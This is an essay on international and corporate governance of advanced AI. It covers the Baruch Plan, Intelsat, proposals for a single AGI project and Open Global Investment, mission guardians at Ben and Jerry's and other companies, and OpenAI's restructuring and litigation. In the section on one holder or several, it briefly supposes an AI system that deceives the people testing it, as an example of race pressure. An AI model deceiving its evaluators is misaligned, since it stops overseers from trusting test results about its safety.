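In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for atomic bombs. The body would have taken over mines and factories from the governments and companies that had them, whereas the Seabed Authority manages minerals that nobody held before. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb. Several proposals for AI now revive the idea of an international owner. Some copy the 1946 plan, and others copy Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments did set up.

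### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer guided its thinking.

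The consultants did not believe that inspectors could enforce a promise not to build bombs. If governments could lawfully mine uranium and run large reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with them. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that only an Atomic Development Authority be allowed to mine and refine uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Any other uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove intent. The consultants thought a secret bomb programme would involve so many illegal steps that no government could hide it.

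The Authority would also do research, including research on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a supposedly safe activity dangerous. It would lease "denatured" material, which the consultants thought unsuitable for bombs, to governments for their own reactors. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible. An AI treaty that exempted systems its drafters thought harmless could contain a similar mistake.

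The Authority's plants would stand in many countries, in rough balance. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would reveal its intentions, and other governments could respond by seizing the plants on theirs. The plan therefore offered warning of an attempt to build a bomb more than a guarantee against one. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, estimated that a country might need twelve months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret.

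### The Baruch Plan and its order of steps

Baruch, a financier, spoke to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants (the speech is reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The five permanent members of the Security Council would have to give up their veto over these penalties. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called this "unrealistic".

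The two American documents together imply this sequence:

1. Governments agree on a charter for the Authority, and the United States discloses only what they need to understand the proposal.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over dangerous plants and research in stages that the charter lays down.
4. Once the controls and penalties are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

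The consultants had openly acknowledged that this gave their own country an advantage. In their chapter on the transition, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, they wrote that American plants would stay in the United States throughout, so that if the plan collapsed the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave the plan after the survey, knowing where the Soviet uranium was and still holding its own bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

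### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then discuss enforcement. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have given them up in return for other countries' promise not to build any.

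A compromise on timing might not have helped, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have given them a list of targets. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The following month Stalin approved a counter-proposal for permanent inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

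Neither government seems to have wanted an agreement much. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables, treats the Soviet proposals largely as a way to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On the American side, General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, thought a Soviet bomb was one or two decades away (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Officials who believed him had little reason to give up their lead. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, although they warn that historians know less about Soviet decisions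 than about American ones.

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

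Baruch quarreled with Gromyko mainly over the veto, but the veto probably mattered less than the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto had almost no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war. Abolishing the veto would not have made other countries any more willing to fight.

### Intelsat

In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries agreed to build and own a global satellite network together. Each member paid part of the cost and had votes in proportion to its share. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with a share of about 61% and also managed the system. The other members could never outvote Comsat, but enough of them together could block important decisions.

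They accepted these terms partly because the United States had the rockets and the technology, and partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary. A permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board and added an assembly in which every country had one vote. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions this gradual shift of power away from the United States and notes that Intelsat never had a monopoly. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites.

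By the 1990s Intelsat was competing with private operators, and in 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. In 2001 its members turned it into a company. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries, but governments no longer ran the network.

A dominant country will sometimes accept a smaller share of control, as the United States did in Intelsat. But the United States gained by admitting other members, because a telephone network becomes more useful to each member as others join. A military lead in AI is worth most to a country when its rivals lack the technology, so that country has a reason to exclude them.

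### One permitted developer

The AI proposal closest to the 1946 plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, keep it highly secure and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrower systems. The countries that signed would share the benefits fairly, while people elsewhere would face the same risks from an accident without any promised share. The paper does not settle how to win political support for the moratorium or how to enforce it.

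Others have called for a "Baruch Plan for AI", including a coalition of that name led by the activist Rufo Guerreschi. If Baruch's proposal were applied directly to AI, an international authority would own or manage the largest data centres and license smaller ones, while member governments would decide its policy and pay its costs. The governments would also have to decide how much to pay the data centres' present owners. The 1946 consultants left compensation for mines to later negotiations, but compensation for data centres would be hard to postpone because a few companies own most of the chips.

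*Cold War to Code War*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, also draws on the Baruch Plan. It attributes the plan's failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing AI agreements to make this politically easier. That may help, but data centres would be harder to police than uranium mines. The consultants could treat every unauthorised uranium mine as a warning because uranium had few other uses. A large data centre may be processing hospital records or training a forbidden model, and the two can look much alike from outside. Inspectors would have to judge what someone was doing inside a lawful building, which was the task the consultants had tried to avoid.

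Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay, suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible for AI than a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, is the nuclear precedent. It checks that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons, but it owns none of their reactors.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat is a useful precedent because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. The usual comparisons are with the Manhattan Project, which had a military purpose, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has a scientific one.

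A later proposal from Forethought includes a draft treaty. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, pay for it and own it, with votes tied to their equity. They would ban training the most advanced systems anywhere else. The United States would hold 52%, so it could outvote all its partners combined on any question decided by simple majority. It might never join without terms like these. But the proposal is also meant to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, which a majority stake does nothing to prevent. For that, the partners would need to rely on other protections, such as shared control over the chips and model weights.

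The owners would receive the profits, as Intelsat's members did. Countries outside the group would get whatever the owners offered them for cooperating and would have no vote on the offer.

Bostrom doubts that an international project could keep its secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* similarly objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. Adding governments to a project means that more people have access and more of the governments involved have an interest in copying the weights, though a national project or a private company can leak too.

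### Open Global Investment

Under Bostrom's own proposal, Open Global Investment, one or more ordinary companies rather than an international body would develop AGI and let people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares. Private investors would provide most of the money, and the country where a company was based, probably the United States, would regulate it. In an August 2025 revision, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already buy shares in several of the companies involved. He presents it as an option to compare with others, and says he has no great conviction that it is right.

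His main argument is that it could start at once, because property and company law already exist, while a treaty could take many years. He also hopes that rival countries would race less hard if they owned part of the leading company, and that investors with political influence would resist any government's attempt to seize it. He suggests capping each country's holdings at, for example, 20%.

Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, class A shares, which anyone could buy, have one vote each, and class C shares, for founders and other key parties, have 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company in class C shares and the public held the other 99% in class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee this.

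Bostrom compares the fairness of his model with that of a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for American state ownership, even if every American had an equal stake. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because investors have to buy their shares, whereas Chad does not have to buy its share of seabed income. An investor who buys at a price that already reflects the expected profits has paid for them, and someone without savings gets nothing.

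Bostrom answers that poor people would have even less influence under most realistic alternatives, and that charities or governments could hold shares on their behalf. Some shareholders would then be trustees for humanity, although the company itself would not be.

### One holder or several

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Forethought favours a single project, at least for a time, because of the race between developers. For example, a developer might find that its new system sometimes deceives the people testing it, and need six months to fix the fault. With a two-year lead it could wait and stay ahead, but if a rival were one month behind, it might release the system anyway or lose its lead to a less careful company.

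Having more developers also creates more chances of an accident. If each of five had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6%. Competition does little to reduce this kind of risk, and may well raise each developer's chance above 2%.

The case against a single holder is that it might abuse its power, and nobody else would have systems strong enough to resist. A secret project can also have very little oversight. Bostrom points out that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the atomic bomb project until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. If AI could do the work of police officers, soldiers and intelligence analysts, a ruler would need fewer people to cooperate and so might be impossible to remove.

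When several companies develop advanced AI, dissatisfied customers and engineers can go elsewhere, and no company can impose its mistakes on everyone. But competition also weakens restraint. Bostrom says that when one company refuses to sell a harmful product, another may sell it instead.

An international project to build advanced AI would need a ban on other developers to stop the race. Without one, the project would be one more competitor, as Intelsat was once Intersputnik began operating. Governments able to enforce a ban could get much of the safety benefit without joint ownership. Joint ownership might still make the ban easier to accept, because each member would know that it was not giving up the technology for good.

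Governments could also have a single project but divide the power to stop it. Bostrom describes data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. If twelve countries held keys and the machines needed messages from five, it would take eight countries withholding theirs to shut the machines down. This would give the partners in an American-led project some control that did not depend on their votes. The arrangement would fail if somebody copied the weights onto other machines, so it would also need very good security and a count of the world's advanced chips.

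A single project with divided control over its off switch looks better than an open race to people who mainly fear an accident. But the switch might fail when it was most needed, so people who mainly fear tyranny have good reason to prefer several developers under common safety rules.

### Where governments stand

No government with a leading AI developer appears to have offered to hand its companies' systems to an international owner. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can license or stop a system. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same year, mainly to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely.

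The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

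The two countries are in one respect better placed to bargain than their predecessors were in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal would have been easier to reach if both sides had been equally strong, and today both have advanced AI developers, so neither would have to disarm alone. But each would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres. An incident channel requires much less of them, since each government can decide what to report.

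## Ben and Jerry's and other companies under mission guardians

A company can bind itself without waiting for a treaty between governments by appointing a mission guardian, a person or body with power to override its investors for the sake of its stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have guardians, but Ben and Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, has the longest experience with them. Its guardians shared control with its owner, the consumer goods company Unilever, for about two decades, then fought Unilever openly and lost. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), by two legal scholars at Harvard, treats the case as a warning about AI companies.

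### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben and Jerry's in 1978 and said it should serve both profits and people. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to share control in order to close the deal.

Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the business and its finances. A board of eleven looked after the company's social mission, the integrity of its brand and its charitable giving. Unilever filled two of the seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board could block any use of the trademark, including a licence, that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. If Unilever broke the agreement, Ben and Jerry's could ask a court for an injunction. On paper,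 these guardians had much more power than the Trusteeship Council, which could only make recommendations.

The limits of the mission were less clear. The documents listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows. The objectives could change as long as they stayed consistent with the company's "historical social mission". In its articles, the company described this mission as progressive but nonpartisan and said it sought to eliminate injustices in "local, national and international communities". A director could read that phrase almost as broadly as the Bishop of Durham could have read "benevolence and liberality".

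For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben and Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included places beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 activists urged the company's board to stop sales there. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger continued selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location. On 19 July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

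The announcement also said that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive added that statement against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that it did not reflect the independent directors' position.

More than thirty American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's main state fund held $111 million of its shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued for breach of contract, and shareholders sued Unilever for allegedly hiding the risks of the boycott, but a court dismissed the shareholders' case.

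In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, who had been a licensee with eighteen months' notice. The settlement made him the owner of the business and let him sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names indefinitely. The board sued, arguing that the transfer broke the 2000 agreement. Unilever and the board settled that December, before any court had ruled on that claim.

In its settlement with the guardians, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly. But Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked the board's public statements.

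Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, keeping a 19.9% stake. Magnum then changed the bylaws of Ben and Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees on the board.

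The former directors say Magnum had no right to do this. Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement and are standard corporate governance (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The Ben & Jerry’s Foundation, a charity that the ice cream company funded, joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying it. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major portions of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

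### Why guardians may do too little or too much

Shareholders who want profit can pay a chief executive in shares and replace one who performs badly. Fried and Reiter argue that neither method works for guardians who appoint themselves. They call these guardians "agents without principals" because nobody outside the group can dismiss them. A company also cannot design a bonus for benefiting society, because the goal is open-ended and there is no agreed way to measure success.

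Critics usually argue that such guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing personally by resisting investors, founders and staff, all of whom may press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians may also do too much, since other people bear the consequences of their decisions. A guardian may care more about taking a stand than about whether it works.

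Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Ben and Jerry's independent directors wanted to end sales in Israel, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell the ice cream there. They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do the public much good, since unguarded competitors could take up the projects those companies turned down. They do not claim that every guardian will fail. They predict that few companies will copy the arrangement at Ben and Jerry's, and they prefer one like Anthropic's, in which a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians. They acknowledge that guardians who can be removed this way are less able to protect the public.

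### Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Patagonia and Bosch

Several large companies have operated for decades under the control of a charity or foundation without a similar crisis. Fried and Reiter say these companies offer little reassurance, because their controlling bodies either want much the same things as investors or have no outside investors to clash with.

The American chocolate maker Hershey has public shareholders, but a charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes and chooses every director. The trustees select their own successors, as the guardians at Ben and Jerry's did. But the trust exists to support a school and depends on Hershey's profits to fund it. A trustee who chose directors willing to sacrifice those profits would fail the schoolchildren as well as the shareholders.

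The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, likewise needs the company's dividends to fund medical research and humanitarian work. Its other main purpose is to give the company a stable basis for business and research, which it can largely achieve by keeping control. Studies have generally found foundation-owned companies fairly profitable.

Even these arrangements can produce conflict. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company, and its share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. The shareholders would have gained from the sale, and the school the trust supports might well have gained too.

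Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, has no outside investors to override. In 2022 its founding family gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and all the other shares to a non-profit. At Bosch, a German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control. A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest.

An AI developer could copy Patagonia or Bosch only if it did not need investors' money, and the leading developers have raised billions of dollars from people who expect a return. Developers could more easily copy Hershey by giving a charity control and a share of the profits, but the charity would then have a financial reason to approve a profitable release that put other people at risk.

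### How far three companies can support the argument

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians whose mission could clash sharply with investors' interests, and two of the three companies had a crisis. Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. The guardians at Ben and Jerry's also worked with Unilever for about twenty years before the crisis, and nobody knows what Unilever would have done without them in those years. It might have closed the Waterbury plant, for example.

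Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to treat the paper's more contestable judgments with care, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. One such judgment is that the decision about Israel fell outside the company's historical mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the agreed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and that Ben and Jerry's had been sold in Israel for decades. They give little weight to the directors' best textual argument, which rests on a phrase about international injustice in the company's articles.

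The financial losses are also hard to attribute. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a very short period, but they note that the company published disappointing results around the same time. They cite a news report for the fall, and its headline gives rising commodity prices as the cause. Gioino gives a loss of $20 to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever also made an unsuccessful £50 billion bid for a consumer health business. The boycott clearly cost Unilever money, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other possible causes.

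A defender of guardians could accept these losses as necessary for the mission, since guardians who never cost investors anything would serve little purpose. Fried and Reiter partly agree. They say an arrangement that harms investors but advances its mission may be working as intended. So to argue that the guardians failed, they must show that the mission suffered too.

Mission guardianship probably failed at Ben and Jerry's if the aim was to stop the sales. If the aim was to avoid taking part in them, the directors were more successful, because Ben and Jerry's itself no longer ran or licensed the Israeli business. The sales continued because Unilever overrode the directors, possibly in breach of its agreement. One could conclude that the guardians had too much power, because they could start a dispute with Unilever, or too little, because they could not win it.

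### The argument that money usually wins

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, defends the more common view that guardians of AI companies will mostly yield to financial pressure. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how companies with public shareholders tend to abandon their social commitments.

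In Hart and Zingales's account, this can happen even when shareholders have good intentions. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to scrap its pollution controls offers $110. A shareholder with 50 of the company's ten million shares would give up $500 by refusing, and would almost certainly not change the result. Most shareholders therefore sell. Directors who want to keep control can anticipate this, so they may scrap the pollution controls themselves to raise the share price before any bidder appears.

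AI companies have tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. The chapter argues that they have guarded against the wrong people, because the companies also pay employees and suppliers partly in shares or rights to future profits. These "superstakeholders", as it calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's value almost tripled in about a year, to $80 billion in early 2024, so its employees stood to lose a lot from any decision that endangered its growth. The company also depended on Microsoft, a major investor, for computing capacity.

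Employees sometimes put safety ahead of profit. Some AI researchers have resigned over safety, and a company that ignored it might struggle to recruit others like them. But supporting a long delay is costly for employees with large shareholdings, and guardians who never see how staff are paid may not realise how little support they have among them.

The chapter and Fried and Reiter's paper disagree less than they appear to, because guardians can do too much and still lose to people with more money or more control over the business. At Ben and Jerry's, the directors entered a dispute that Unilever could end by transferring the Israeli business. OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company in 2023 but backed down when most of the staff threatened to leave.

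The two arguments lead to different remedies. Investors who can dismiss guardians have some protection against reckless ones, but the same power makes timid guardians more likely to give in. Paying AI researchers less in shares and more in cash would address the chapter's concern, though young companies seldom have enough cash. Another option is to let an outsider with no stake in the profits dismiss guardians for recklessness or neglect. A state's attorney general could do this, but the Hershey case suggests that an elected official may put local voters ahead of the people the trust was meant to serve.

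## OpenAI and the duty to benefit all of humanity

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has said since 2015 that it works for the benefit of humanity, and it has twice changed the legal arrangements behind that promise. It began as a charity, which in 2019 set up a company whose investors could earn only a limited profit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this limit with ordinary shares. Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued over the move towards profit. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its promise.

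### From a charity to capped profits

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. They announced that it would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without having to earn a financial return. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Altman's trial testimony, in which he gave another reason for founding it: "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

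A public official can enforce the duties that a nonprofit's directors owe to its purpose, as with a charitable trust. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, said "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI's directors already had a duty to the nonprofit's purpose, and the Charter explained how they understood it. Publishing the Charter could not give eight billion people a right to sue OpenAI. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. Its example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within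 two years.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. If a first-round investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which was when its founders most wanted the gains to be shared.

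The nonprofit's board still managed the company and kept control of AGI, so Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Microsoft nevertheless became a powerful partner, investing more than $13 billion from 2019 and reportedly claiming about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They had the legal power to do this without the consent of Microsoft or any other investor.

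Over the following weekend Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who joined him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many owned rights to future profits that they would soon have a chance to sell at a high price. Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

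The New York Times reported at the time that when executives warned the board the company might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. She was right about the Charter, since a duty to humanity does not require OpenAI to survive. But the board could not have shut the work down. If Altman and the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same systems for a company with no charitable purpose. A director who cared only about humanity might therefore have brought Altman back.

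It is also uncertain how much the dismissal had to do with safety. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by a law firm, which attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. If so, the two explanations are hard to separate, because directors who can't rely on what they are told can't supervise safety.

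### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, were already reviewing OpenAI's plans, and in May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. That September Taylor, by then the board's chair, promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would hold "the authority that guides our future".

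The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former employee and other campaigners who had opposed the change, compares the outcome with what came before and with what OpenAI first proposed:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
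|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion, with no profit above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant |
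| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's share at roughly 27%, with employees, former employees and other investors holding the remaining 47%. The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

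Whether the Foundation got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. At moderate values 26% is clearly better than 2%, but at extreme values the old arrangement might have been worth far more, since everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the company's potential profits and gave up the bulk of them. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

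The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them, using powers attached to a special class of shares. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or creates other shares with a vote on directors. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the special shares, but the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

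Other shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders dismiss a director, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the shareholdings of October 2025, about nine tenths of the shares outside the Foundation would have to be voted in favor to remove a director against its wishes. That is a strong protection, but it will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

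The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors of OpenAI Group must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. The California agreement explicitly mentions releases but not training. The committee could perhaps stop a training run as a "mitigation measure", but its detailed powers are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

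Seven of the eight Foundation directors listed on OpenAI's website in June 2026, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The other three members OpenAI named to the committee in September 2024 sit on both boards.

The attorneys general wanted a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he too will be a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's text requires one "current" director in addition to Kolter, and Christiano was not on the board when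 OpenAI signed it.

A person on the boards of both the Foundation and the company owes duties to each. When the Foundation decides whether to replace the company's directors, most of the people voting are deciding whether to replace themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and this argument has some merit, since directors who attend both boards will know more about the business. California requires these directors to take yearly training on which duties apply when. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart.

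### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that the defendants had breached it by turning a charity into a profitable business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, and in April 2026 he also demanded Altman's resignation and a restructuring, as Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported.

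The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about a journal entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself and had tried to merge it with Tesla, his car company. They argued that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company and testified that it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

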